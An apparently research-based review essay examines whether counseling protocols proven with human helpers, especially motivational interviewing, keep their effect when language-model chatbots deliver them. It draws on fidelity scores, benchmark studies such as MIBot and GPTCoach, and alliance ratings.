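# Do counseling protocols validated for human helpers transfer to language models?

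## Counseling protocols, and what it means for one to transfer

A counseling protocol is a written procedure for what a helper should do and say, and in what order, with a given kind of client. Therapists, crisis-line staff, school nurses and volunteers with a few hours of training all work from protocols. Researchers have tested some of these protocols in trials with human helpers and found that clients who received them did better than similar clients who did not.

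Many people now take the same troubles to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on language models, AI systems that write text by predicting what comes next. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that up to one in eight US adolescents have turned to general-purpose or companion chatbots for this kind of support, and that these products lack clinical validation. A developer can quickly paste a protocol proven with human helpers into a model's instructions, but the protocol transfers only if it keeps its effect when the model delivers it instead of a trained person.

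### Three families of protocol

A brief intervention is a structured conversation of one or a few short sessions meant to change a behavior or reduce a risk. Emma Giles and colleagues described a typical one in the *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA* (2017). Pastoral staff in English schools talked for 30 minutes with 14- and 15-year-olds whose answers to a screening question suggested risky drinking. A comparison group got only the school's usual alcohol education, and the researchers planned to compare the two groups' drinking twelve months later.

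Gatekeeper training is a short course that teaches non-specialists to notice when someone may be at risk of suicide, ask about it, and guide them to help. One example, QPR ("Question, Persuade, Refer"), teaches people such as teachers and coworkers to ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves, offer to find help, and connect them with it.

A crisis protocol is the set of steps a service follows when someone may be in immediate danger. A crisis-line worker judges how close the danger is and in some cases calls emergency services. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that clinicians who take such steps act under a duty of care and within enforceable legal limits, and that chatbots do not. One person they consulted suggested thinking of chatbots as gatekeepers instead of emergency services. The chatbot would then have a smaller job, but it would still depend on someone else to provide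 the care.

### How researchers validate a protocol

Before researchers test a protocol, they write a manual, so that helpers in different cities do recognizably the same thing, and they train the helpers to follow it. *The Canadian Healthy Life Trajectories Initiative (HeLTI) Trial*, the fidelity plan for a lifestyle program offered before pregnancy, uses a framework from the US National Institutes of Health with five parts: the design of the intervention, the training of providers, what the providers deliver, whether participants understand it and can use the skills, and whether they use those skills outside the sessions.

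Fidelity is how closely a helper's behavior matches what the protocol prescribes. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, separate adherence (whether the therapist used the prescribed techniques at all) from competence (whether the therapist used them skillfully and at the right moment). They use "integrity" to cover both, along with whether the therapist avoided methods that belong to other treatments. The best way to check fidelity is laborious because more than one rater has to score a random sample of recorded sessions, using a tested scale with a detailed scoring manual.

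The comparison group also matters, because people's scores change even without help. In a Brazilian trial from the same INEBRIA proceedings, nurses ran four group sessions for risky drinkers while a control group got a flyer. The flyer group's average score on a standard drinking questionnaire fell from 13.1 to 9.8 after 30 days, then returned to 13.0. A study with no comparison group that stopped at 30 days might have counted a similar dip as a success. The nurses' group went from 15.9 to 6.4 and stayed there, although only 44 people completed the whole trial.

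The comparison group in a trial may be a waitlist control, which gets nothing until the trial ends, or an active control, which gets some other help or activity. To put results on one scale, researchers report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

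The choice of control affects how to interpret a protocol's measured effect. Most therapies share some ingredients, such as attention, warmth and the expectation of help, which psychologists call common factors. *Where are the specific ingredients* examines an old dispute over whether these factors or the techniques in the manuals produce most of the benefit. An active control usually supplies some common factors, so a protocol's effect over an active control tends to be smaller than its effect over a waitlist and comes closer to isolating the technique.

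### Rule-based and generative chatbots

A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree or matches keywords to choose replies that people wrote in advance. A generative chatbot uses a language model to write its replies during the conversation. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) adds a hybrid class, including Wysa and Youper, that combines scripted safeguards with software that interprets what the user typed.

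Developers of a rule-based chatbot mostly determine how closely it follows the protocol when they write the script. The program can misread a user and take the wrong branch, but it cannot improvise. A generative chatbot improvises all the time, which is its appeal, but this can also lead it away from the protocol. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the script of a rule-based chatbot as instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. In early tests, the chatbot kept to the protocol less when they allowed it more conversational freedom, so they made it go through seven phases in a fixed order.

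A trial of a rule-based chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a generative one, even if both use the same protocol. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) pooled eight studies of rule-based chatbots and found an effect on depression of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). For generative chatbots the estimate was higher, at 0.41, but it came from three studies, and its interval of −0.73 to 1.55 includes both substantial harm and a benefit larger than most psychotherapy achieves.

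The older evidence is also about products that developers are leaving behind. Zhang observes in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* that most earlier reviews covered scripted or retrieval-based systems. Woebot, often described as the first therapy chatbot, shut down its app in 2025, which *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* treats as a sign of the shift to generative systems. Results also do not transfer easily from one generative chatbot to another. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version, so readers often cannot tell whether the tested system still exists.

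### The chain a protocol works through

A protocol helps a client when its instructions shape the helper's behavior, the client responds to that behavior, and the response leads to a better outcome, such as less drinking or a lower depression score. Gatekeeper and crisis protocols also depend on action outside the conversation, such as a friend coming over, a clinic finding an appointment, or an ambulance arriving.

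Researchers have measured two of these links in motivational interviewing (MI), a counseling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 primary studies with human helpers. The share of a helper's behavior that fit MI correlated at 0.11 with the share of the client's talk that favored change. More talk in favor of change was associated with less of the risky behavior later, with a correlation of −0.16. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak. If the helper's technique affected the client's behavior only through this talk, the correlation between technique and behavior would be about −0.02, the product of the two.

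Results are similar for psychotherapy in general. Power and colleagues found no significant association between adherence and outcome across 62 studies. Competence correlated with outcome at 0.17, or about 3% of the variation in outcome between clients, but only in studies whose statistics ignored that clients share therapists. Integrity correlated with outcome at 0.15 or 0.23, depending on the study design.

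Technique may still matter despite the low correlations. Most therapists in trials have had training and supervision, so their technique tends to vary fairly little, which lowers its correlation with outcomes. A language model might fall well outside that range, for instance by skipping a central step every time, and the human data provide little evidence about what happens then. They are still evidence against treating a high fidelity score as a stand-in for benefit.

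Definitions of fidelity differ on whether it includes clients' use of their new skills in daily life. The NIH framework includes it. *Fidelity considerations in translational research* describes a later model, by Gearing and colleagues, that counts it as part of efficacy instead, on the grounds that a clinician can deliver a treatment faithfully to someone who remains unable or unwilling to apply it. The later model seems better suited to chatbots because it separates what the software did from what the person did next.

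### Three claims that a chatbot "works"

Saying that a protocol works with a language model could mean that the model says what the protocol prescribes, that clients respond as hoped, or that outcomes improve as much as they do with a human counselor. These are different senses of transfer, and each needs its own evidence.

Expert ratings of transcripts can support the claim that a model gives the right responses. Kuhlmeier and colleagues had ten clinicians rate 48 chatbot sessions of behavioral activation, a treatment for depression in which the client plans rewarding activities. The chatbot completed all seven phases in every session and averaged 4.03 on a fidelity scale from 0 to 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory for human therapists. It scored lowest, at 2.92, on explaining why rewards matter. This is decent evidence about the chatbot's side of the conversation. But GPT-4o played the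 clients, and the clinicians rated them 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. With no real patients, the study could not measure whether the treatment reduced depression.

A fluent, kind reply is not enough to support even this claim. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the example of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the client revisits the memory in detail. A model that calms the client too early would score well for empathy but remove the part of the treatment that is supposed to help the client.

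Studies need real clients to test whether people respond as hoped, by opening up, voicing their own reasons for change, or agreeing to call someone. Many studies also measure the therapeutic alliance, meaning the client's bond with the helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) scores fidelity, alliance and patient progress separately, which seems right because a client can like a chatbot a great deal and still be depressed.

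Testing the claim about outcomes requires a trial with a comparison group, and few research teams have run one. In *World Psychiatry*, Hua and colleagues sorted chatbot studies into technical tests, feasibility tests and tests of clinical efficacy. Only 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, and 77% were in early validation.

### How much of the effect survives

Suppose the outcome data exist. The natural summary is the share of the human effect that the AI retains:

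retained share = (AI − control) / (human − same control)

Each term is an average outcome on a common scale, scored so that higher is better. The AI and the human counselor must be compared with the same control, as an invented example shows. Suppose one trial finds that an AI beats a waitlist by 0.6, and another finds that a human counselor beats an active control by 0.4. Comparing those two numbers directly makes the AI look better. But suppose also that the active control beats the waitlist by 0.4. The human then beats the waitlist by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the AI retains 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the human effect.

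| Invented figures | Against the waitlist | Against the active control |
|---|---|---|
| Human counselor | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share retained | 75% | 50% |

The right-hand column uses the same numbers but compares both helpers with the active control, which also provides attention and activity. On this comparison, the AI retains a smaller share of the human helper's effect, one half. Both figures are correct, but a retained share means little unless the control is named.

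All of this assumes that effects add up across trials. For that, the trials need similar clients, the same active control, and similar outcome measures taken at similar times. They also need a similar spread of scores, because the effect size divides by it. A trial that enrolls only mild cases will usually have a narrower spread, and so a larger *d* for the same improvement in points. Real trials rarely match this well. Uncertainty in the inputs also makes the retained share uncertain. If the human effect were exactly 0.8, the interval that Du and colleagues report for generative chatbots and depression would give a retained share anywhere from about −90% to 190%.

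The more direct approach is a noninferiority trial, which sets out to show that a new treatment is not worse than an established one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The standard account is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance for manufacturers from the FDA, the US drug regulator. The widest margin it allows equals the whole effect the established treatment had over placebo in earlier trials, so passing with that margin shows only that the new drug has some effect. Usually the margin is tighter, set at the largest loss that clinicians would accept. For the clot-dissolving drug reteplase, the FDA started from a cautious estimate that the older drug lowered death rates by 2.1 percentage points. It required reteplase to keep at least half of that effect, a retained share of 50%, and so set the margin at 1.05 points.

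A chatbot could therefore pass a noninferiority test and still be measurably worse than the counselor. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency distinguishes absolute efficacy, over a putative placebo, from relative efficacy, against an active comparator.

Noninferiority trials are especially hard to interpret for depression and anxiety. A two-armed trial has no untreated group, so researchers must assume that the established treatment worked as well as it had before. The FDA lists both conditions among those where even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. Its guidance is about drugs, but the same reasoning applies to counseling. If a chatbot and a counselor do equally well, both may have helped, or neither. Dropout and poor attendance also make the chatbot look noninferior, because they shrink the difference between the groups. Adding a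 third group to the same trial, on a waitlist or an active control, would largely solve these problems. It would also let researchers measure the retained share directly, without adding effects from different trials.

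## Motivational interviewing: whether the model uses the technique correctly

Motivational interviewing is convenient for checking whether a language model follows a counseling manual, because its developers defined good technique by behaviors that a rater can count. Counselors use it mostly with people who are ambivalent about changing, such as smokers who know that smoking harms them but keep smoking.

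### How a session works

The counselor begins with open questions, which can't be answered with yes or no, such as "What would be good about not smoking?" The counselor then responds to the client's answer with a reflection. A simple reflection restates the client's words, and a complex one adds to them, for instance by linking them to an earlier remark. *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022) describes a scripted chatbot for smokers. When someone reported smoking within five minutes of waking, the chatbot replied, "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day." The counselor also affirms the client's strengths or efforts and asks permission before offering information. The counselor avoids arguing and giving unrequested advice, because both invite the client to defend the habit.

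Counselors use motivational interviewing to change what the client says. Change talk is anything the client says in favor of changing, and sustain talk is anything in favor of carrying on or about why change would be too hard. Ambivalent clients go back and forth between the two. The counselor leaves planning until late, because asking for a quit date too early can push the client away from quitting. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) treat a drop in sustain talk as the cue to start planning.

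What the counselor chooses to reflect matters. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analyzes 66 sessions between therapists and patients with schizophrenia, statement by statement. Patients usually responded with change talk to reflections about taking medication and with sustain talk to reflections about not taking it. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of the patients' next statements were sustain talk and 8% were change talk.

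### How raters score fidelity

One of the two coding systems that raters mostly use is the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), in which a rater labels every statement by either speaker. The rater can then calculate how much of the counselor's behavior is consistent with MI, how much of the client's combined change and sustain talk is change talk, and the counselor's ratio of reflections to questions. A counselor who offers 12 reflections and asks 8 questions has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the counselor asks more than they reflect, which can make a session feel like filling out an intake form.

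The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) covers only the counselor. Besides counting behaviors, the rater gives four overall scores from 1 to 5, which *MIThinker* (2026) lists as cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The first pair makes up the technical score and the second pair the relational score. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, use these thresholds:

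| MITI measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

These are minimum scores for people learning a difficult skill, so 95% complex reflections is not necessarily better than 60%. Jha and colleagues note that earlier researchers considered very high shares undesirable.

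### What MI achieves with human counselors

Schwenker and colleagues pooled 93 randomized trials with 22,776 people in Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* (2023). Compared with no intervention, motivational interviewing reduced alcohol or drug use by 0.48 standard deviations right after treatment, 0.20 at short-term follow-up and 0.12 at medium-term follow-up. Compared with other active treatments, the effect was between 0.03 and 0.08, and the reviewers could not distinguish it from zero at any point. The best-supported benefit was 0.24 in both the medium and long term, compared with assessment and feedback without counseling. The reviewers judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias.

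A chatbot that delivered MI as well as a person would therefore look useful compared with a waitlist but show little advantage over another decent treatment.

The evidence for MI delivered by humans is weaker still for smoking, which most of the MI chatbots described below target. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people quit smoking* concludes that there is too little evidence to tell whether MI helps. Smokers who got more intensive MI were 23% more likely to quit than those who got less, but the difference disappeared when the reviewers dropped three studies at risk of bias. So if an MI chatbot doesn't help smokers quit, the reason may be MI itself rather than the chatbot.

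Developers also cannot use the trials behind MI's reputation to predict how much benefit to expect from a given MITI score. In their review, Schwenker and colleagues ask counselors to follow and report quality standards, so that future reviews include only trials in which the treatment really was MI. Jha and colleagues go further and read the review as showing that most effectiveness studies never measured fidelity, so nobody knows what actually worked.

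### MIBot

Ali and colleagues, a team of engineers and clinicians in Toronto, built MIBot to move ambivalent smokers toward a decision to quit. It runs on GPT-4o with one long prompt. The team started with a short prompt that told the model to use its knowledge of motivational interviewing, and tried it on simulated smokers and on researchers playing smokers. The early chatbot talked too much, made assumptions about how much the client smoked, and raised smoking before building any rapport. Clinicians reviewed the transcripts and the team revised the prompt. The clinicians also had the team add instructions on when to start planning.

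Three observer agents, each a separate copy of GPT-4o with its own prompt, watch the conversation:

- A moderator checks each reply for possible harm, including any suggestion to smoke, before the client sees it. The team set it to err toward false alarms. If it objects, the system writes a new reply, up to five times. In the study it never needed more than four.
- An off-track classifier looks for clients who deliberately steer away from smoking. It errs the other way, giving the client the benefit of the doubt. The researchers used it to find participants who were not taking part seriously.
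- An end classifier notices when either side wants to stop. The counselor then summarizes the conversation and asks whether the client would like to continue.

These agents mostly guard against harm and wasted sessions. None of them checks whether a reflection was a good one.

To score fidelity, the team had GPT-4o label the transcripts using MISC categories. They compared its labels with those of four human raters on ten transcripts and found substantial agreement. They also had GPT-4o label a public collection of human counseling demonstrations that its creators had sorted by quality.

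| Average per transcript | Low-quality human | High-quality human | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent share | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflections per question | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Change talk share | 23% | 53% | 59% |

MIBot clearly does better than poor counseling, but its lead over good counseling is less secure. The human transcripts are demonstrations from websites and cover drinking and drug use as well as smoking. The program also counted every question as MI-consistent, whereas the MISC formula counts only open ones. Ali and colleagues think this made little difference because neither group asked many closed questions. MIBot was well behind the good counselors on reflections per question, a measure on which it is harder to score well just by avoiding mistakes.

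The team then studied 106 smokers, recruited online and paid to take part, who talked with MIBot for a median of 19 minutes. Their confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 out of 10 to 4.6 straight after the conversation and was 4.5 a week later. The importance they placed on quitting rose by half a point. The change in their readiness to quit, from 5.2 to 5.5, was not statistically significant. The team chose confidence as its main measure because earlier research found it the best predictor of quitting.

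Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the rise MIBot caused. The researchers had picked these people from a pool of 159, mostly because their confidence was low. Some had probably scored low only that day and would have scored higher a week later anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Paid participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Confidence also rose after people used earlier versions with much less MI. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* reports that the confidence of 97 participants rose by 0.8 in the week after they used a fully scripted predecessor of MIBot. The gain was 1.3 with a later version that combined scripted questions with generated reflections. The trend is encouraging, but the groups started from different levels of confidence.

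### Why models drift toward advice

MIBot's score depends on a carefully built prompt. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such prompting contributes. Its chatbot, built on GPT-4, coaches people to exercise, using a chain of prompts that track the stage of the conversation and choose an MI strategy before writing each reply. Sixteen people used it, and trained human raters coded the sessions with the MITI.

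The raters coded about 62% of GPTCoach's behaviors as MI-consistent, about 31% as giving information, which counts as neutral, and 6.7% as inconsistent, mainly persuasion without permission. The MI-consistent and neutral codes together make up 93%, which is close to MIBot's figure only because it includes the neutral codes. GPTCoach's replies were two to three times as long as the users' messages. One experienced rater compared GPTCoach's scores to those of counselors in training. When users voiced a reason to change, GPTCoach tended to respond with encouragement or advice instead of drawing out more, as a skilled counselor would.

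Jörke and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same messages without the prompt chain, using only the basic instructions. It persuaded without permission in 43.1% of replies, compared with 8.1% for GPTCoach, and asked questions in 20.0%, compared with 98.1% for GPTCoach. They suggest this happens because developers train models by rewarding helpful answers to single questions, which favors solving the user's problem immediately.

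*AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a tailored prompt reduced GPT-4's inappropriate advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though GPT-4 remained slightly behind the therapists overall. Both studies used a model that is now several generations old, and newer models may need less correction. But a general-purpose chatbot has no MI prompt when someone opens it to talk about drinking.

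### The NIMHANS benchmark

Jha and colleagues, most of them at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS), compared ten models with an addiction psychiatrist, using two sets of transcripts. The first set had 96 written transcripts based on training videos and remembered client conversations, and the psychiatrist had unlimited time to compose the best counselor lines she could. The second had 34 transcripts of recorded sessions with real patients. The three strongest models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and the open-weight Gemma 3) were tested on this set too. The raters did not know which lines came from a person.

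On the written transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least "fair" on all four MITI measures, and the best scored about the same as the psychiatrist. On the clinical transcripts, the models did much better than the psychiatrist. At least 96% of their reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, and they offered at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with 1.2. Gemini ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7, even though the ranking penalized long replies.

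The models' replies were long, with medians of 27 to 46 words against the psychiatrist's 7. The median clinical session had about 63 counselor turns, so at those lengths a model would produce roughly 1,700 to 2,900 words, while the clients, at 19 words a turn, spoke about 1,200. MI depends on clients hearing themselves argue for change, and these clients would have spent most of the session listening. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the models' lead may be a measurement artifact. A counselor's "yeah" may be the most natural and helpful response at some moments, but the MITI gives credit for a complex reflection and none for a "yeah".

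In a separate test, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the human's lines from the models' and were right 56% of the time, no better than chance. Two-thirds of the transcripts came from a model, so they would have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time, and 56% by answering "AI" at random two-thirds of the time. However, this test used only the written transcripts, in which a specialist had taken time to polish the human lines. In the clinical transcripts, the difference in length alone would probably have shown which lines were the models'.

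#### What frozen client lines leave out

The benchmark's main limitation is that its clients could not react to the model. At each turn, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one counselor line. The researchers then removed that line from the context and moved to the next turn of the original, so the client's next words always responded to the human counselor.

In one clinical transcript, a client recalls that his father drank his liquor straight, and the psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?" The client says no and describes how his father drank. In place of that question, one of the models wrote that the experience had drawn a clear line for the client about drinking. This may be a fine reflection, or it may have been wrong or ended the story. The transcript doesn't show which, because it continues with the client's answer to the psychiatrist regardless of what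 the model wrote.

This setup also gives the models an advantage, because the psychiatrist's short questions had already drawn out the material the models reflected back. And a model never has to recover from its own mistakes or keep a client interested through sixty long reflections in a row.

Models have scored lower when the client could respond to them. Jha and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair." In another test, with a model playing the client, the counselor models scored between 2 and 3.5. Those studies used older models and, in some cases, simpler prompts or Japanese dialogue, so the fixed client lines may explain only part of the difference. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*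 (2026) also uses simulated clients. These clients can react, but Jha and colleagues warn that they tend to be unrealistically agreeable, which is a serious flaw in a test of how well a counselor handles reluctance.

### Whether the technique itself matters

If MI technique produces the benefit, a chatbot that uses it should do better than a similar chatbot that does not. Two tests of this by He and colleagues used chatbots whose replies people had written in advance. Scripting suits this question well because it let the researchers control exactly how much MI each group got.

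In the 2022 experiment, 153 smokers talked with either an MI-style chatbot or a neutral one. The neutral chatbot said things like "Got it, let's move on" where the MI one reflected what the smoker had said. The two groups did not differ significantly in engagement, alliance or perceived empathy. Motivation to quit rose from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10 overall, by about the same amount in both groups. Without the neutral group, the rise would have looked like a success for MI. However, the two chatbots may have been too similar to show a difference, since participants rated the MI one 3.72 out of 5 for MI style and the neutral one 3.50.

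He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, then tested a stronger contrast by giving 229 smokers either an MI chatbot or a confrontational one, which challenged their excuses and gave unrequested facts about risk. Participants easily noticed the difference and found the MI chatbot more empathic and more satisfying to talk to, but the groups were practically equal at the end on intention to quit and on confidence that they could resist smoking. The final gap in intention was 0.35 points on the same scale, or about 0.12 standard deviations. In an exploratory analysis, intention rose more between the first and second sessions with the MI chatbot.

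He and colleagues note a similar pattern in the few studies that compared the two styles in human counselors. Clients of MI counselors were more satisfied and less resistant, but they did not drink or use drugs significantly less.

These experiments cannot rule out a small benefit. Their participants were mostly students who smoked about five cigarettes a day, and the researchers chose sample sizes that could detect small-to-medium effects at best. When human counselors deliver MI, its advantage over other active treatments is less than 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

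### Controlled trials of generative MI chatbots

There appears to be no published controlled trial of a generative MI chatbot for smoking or drinking. The 2025 scoping review *New Doc on the Block* covers 15 studies of AI-delivered MI, three of them randomized. All three compared an MI-style chatbot with one using another style, and two are the experiments by He and colleagues. By Jha and colleagues' count, only six of the 15 studies checked fidelity to MI.

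Newer studies come close to filling this gap but do not fill it. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative chatbot with 23 smokers to see whether they would use it and whether it followed its instructions. *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a randomized trial with patients who had alcohol use disorder, but its virtual agent follows a dialogue tree.

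Chatbots in general seem to help smokers quit. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomized trials with 58,796 people, in which those who got a conversational agent were 29% more likely to be abstinent at six months. The agents ranged from app-based counselors to avatars delivering a therapy other than MI, so the result does not isolate the effect of MI. A better-known result comes from QuitBot, which Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues developed and tested in *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (2024). *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) gives QuitBot's 30-day abstinence rate as 63%, against 38.5% with a government text-messaging program. The 63% counts only people who completed the program, and people who drop out of such programs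 are often still smoking.

The MIBot team plans a randomized trial against a simpler digital intervention, but a trial about cancer screening has a more informative design. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) randomized adults to no message, expert-written material, a single AI-written message, or a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use MI. Comparing the last two groups separates the value of a conversation from that of AI-written text. In a smoking trial, it would also be worth adding a group that has a conversation of the same length with the same model, without the MI instructions.

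### From a high score to a benefit

Studies of human counselors give some reason to think that fidelity to MI matters. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes 97 brief interventions in an emergency department, where MI-consistent behavior was the only kind of counselor behavior significantly more likely to be followed by change talk. But *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarizes a meta-analysis in which MI-consistent counselors heard both more change talk and more sustain talk, the other side of the client's ambivalence. The proportion of change talk predicted whether clients changed their behavior, but the amount did not.

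Even taken at face value, MIBot's lead in fidelity would predict very little improvement in behavior. MIBot scored 6 points above the high-quality human transcripts, or about 0.6 of their standard deviation. Magill and colleagues' results from human sessions imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between technique and later behavior by way of change talk. Multiplying the two gives an expected improvement of about 0.01 standard deviations. This assumes the correlations are causal and counts only the benefit that passes through change talk. A chatbot could help in other ways, such as by being available at midnight, but a MISC score would not measure those.

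Another problem is that the scores were built to detect lapses human counselors make, such as getting impatient and lecturing, or running out of things to reflect and falling back on questions. A rater can tell a good counselor from a poor one by counting these lapses, but a model with a decent prompt rarely makes them. Jha and colleagues found no MI-inconsistent behavior in any of their ten models on the written transcripts. When nearly every model gets close to full marks, the score can't distinguish better models from worse ones.

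Reflections on the client's reasons to keep smoking count the same as reflections on a reason to quit, though the two had opposite effects in the schizophrenia sessions. He and colleagues cite research in which simple reflections worked as well as complex ones, so the models' high share of complex reflections (96%) may not help. The same research found that affirmation was the only technique that both increased change talk and reduced sustain talk. On the written transcripts, the psychiatrist produced more affirming, autonomy-supporting and collaborative statements than any model, and most of the models used few of them. But the evidence from human helpers on such statements conflicts, since nine out of ten drew a neutral response in the schizophrenia sessions.

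Low fidelity scores are more trustworthy than high ones. If a chatbot uses unprompted persuasion in 43% of its replies, that is a good reason not to release it as an MI counselor, and a developer can find this out in an afternoon without putting a client at risk. If two chatbots both score above 90%, the share of change talk from real clients is a better way to compare them, and how many of those clients have quit six months later is better still.

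## Trust, empathy and knowing the helper is a machine

Fidelity scores measure what the counselor says, but not whether the client trusts the counselor enough to come back next week and do the unpleasant parts of treatment. Many psychotherapists think that trust matters at least as much as technique.

### The therapeutic alliance

The psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance into three parts (bond, goals and tasks) in the 1970s and meant them to fit every kind of therapy. Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire, most often a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives typical items, such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on."

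A therapist and client can disagree and still have a good alliance. In a session that Flückiger and colleagues reproduce, a man in treatment for anxiety complains that his thought diary is "damned silly stuff" and wants the therapist to tell him what to do. The therapist asks what seems silly about the diary, without dropping it or insisting on it. The man turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to, and the two can then work out how to go on.

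Across 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.28, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in how well clients do. That is small, but larger than the roughly 3% that Power and colleagues found for therapists' competence. The correlation was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions. Correlations were also lower for substance use (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15).

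None of this proves that a stronger alliance helps clients recover. Clients who are already improving have a reason to like their therapist, and hopeful people may both get on with their therapists and recover. Researchers can't randomly assign clients to a bad relationship, so they adjust for other explanations instead. In 66 studies that adjusted for factors such as initial severity and early improvement, the correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Studies that follow clients from session to session also find that a stronger alliance tends to come before a drop in symptoms. But *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis in which the relationship between alliance and symptoms ran in both directions over the first seven sessions. The alliance probably contributes to recovery, but less than the raw correlation suggests.

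The same Swedish paper cites a finding that differences between therapists in the alliances they form predict outcomes better than differences between the clients of one therapist. Everyone who uses a given chatbot has, in effect, the same therapist, so differences in how strongly they bond with it mostly reflect the users. In human therapy, differences of this kind are less predictive of outcomes.

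### How users rate Therabot and MIBot

The best-known alliance ratings for a generative chatbot come from the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with in-person providers. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so the comparison is with patients in other studies. Therabot's users had volunteered to try a chatbot, so people who hate the idea would not have enrolled.

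Participants' behavior is harder to explain as politeness. They used Therabot for about six hours on average, often started conversations themselves, and wrote more at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend." This is decent evidence of attachment, but it provides little evidence about agreement on goals and tasks.

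The ratings of MIBot, the smoking chatbot, are less favorable. Ali and colleagues asked their 106 participants to complete the CARE measure, ten questions about a clinician's empathy, scored out of 50 in total. MIBot averaged 42. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48% of their patients gave a perfect score, compared with 11% of MIBot's users. MIBot's partly scripted predecessor had averaged 36, so writing every reply with a language model seems to have helped.

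MIBot did particularly badly on the questions about showing interest in the participant as a whole person and helping to make a plan of action. Ali and colleagues suggest that the model may lack emotional intelligence or skill at collaborating. The low planning score may simply reflect the protocol, because the team had told MIBot to put off planning until the client argued less for smoking, and some clients may never have reached that point in 19 minutes. The low score on the whole-person question is more worrying, because a nurse may have known the patient for years, while MIBot had only what the client had just typed.

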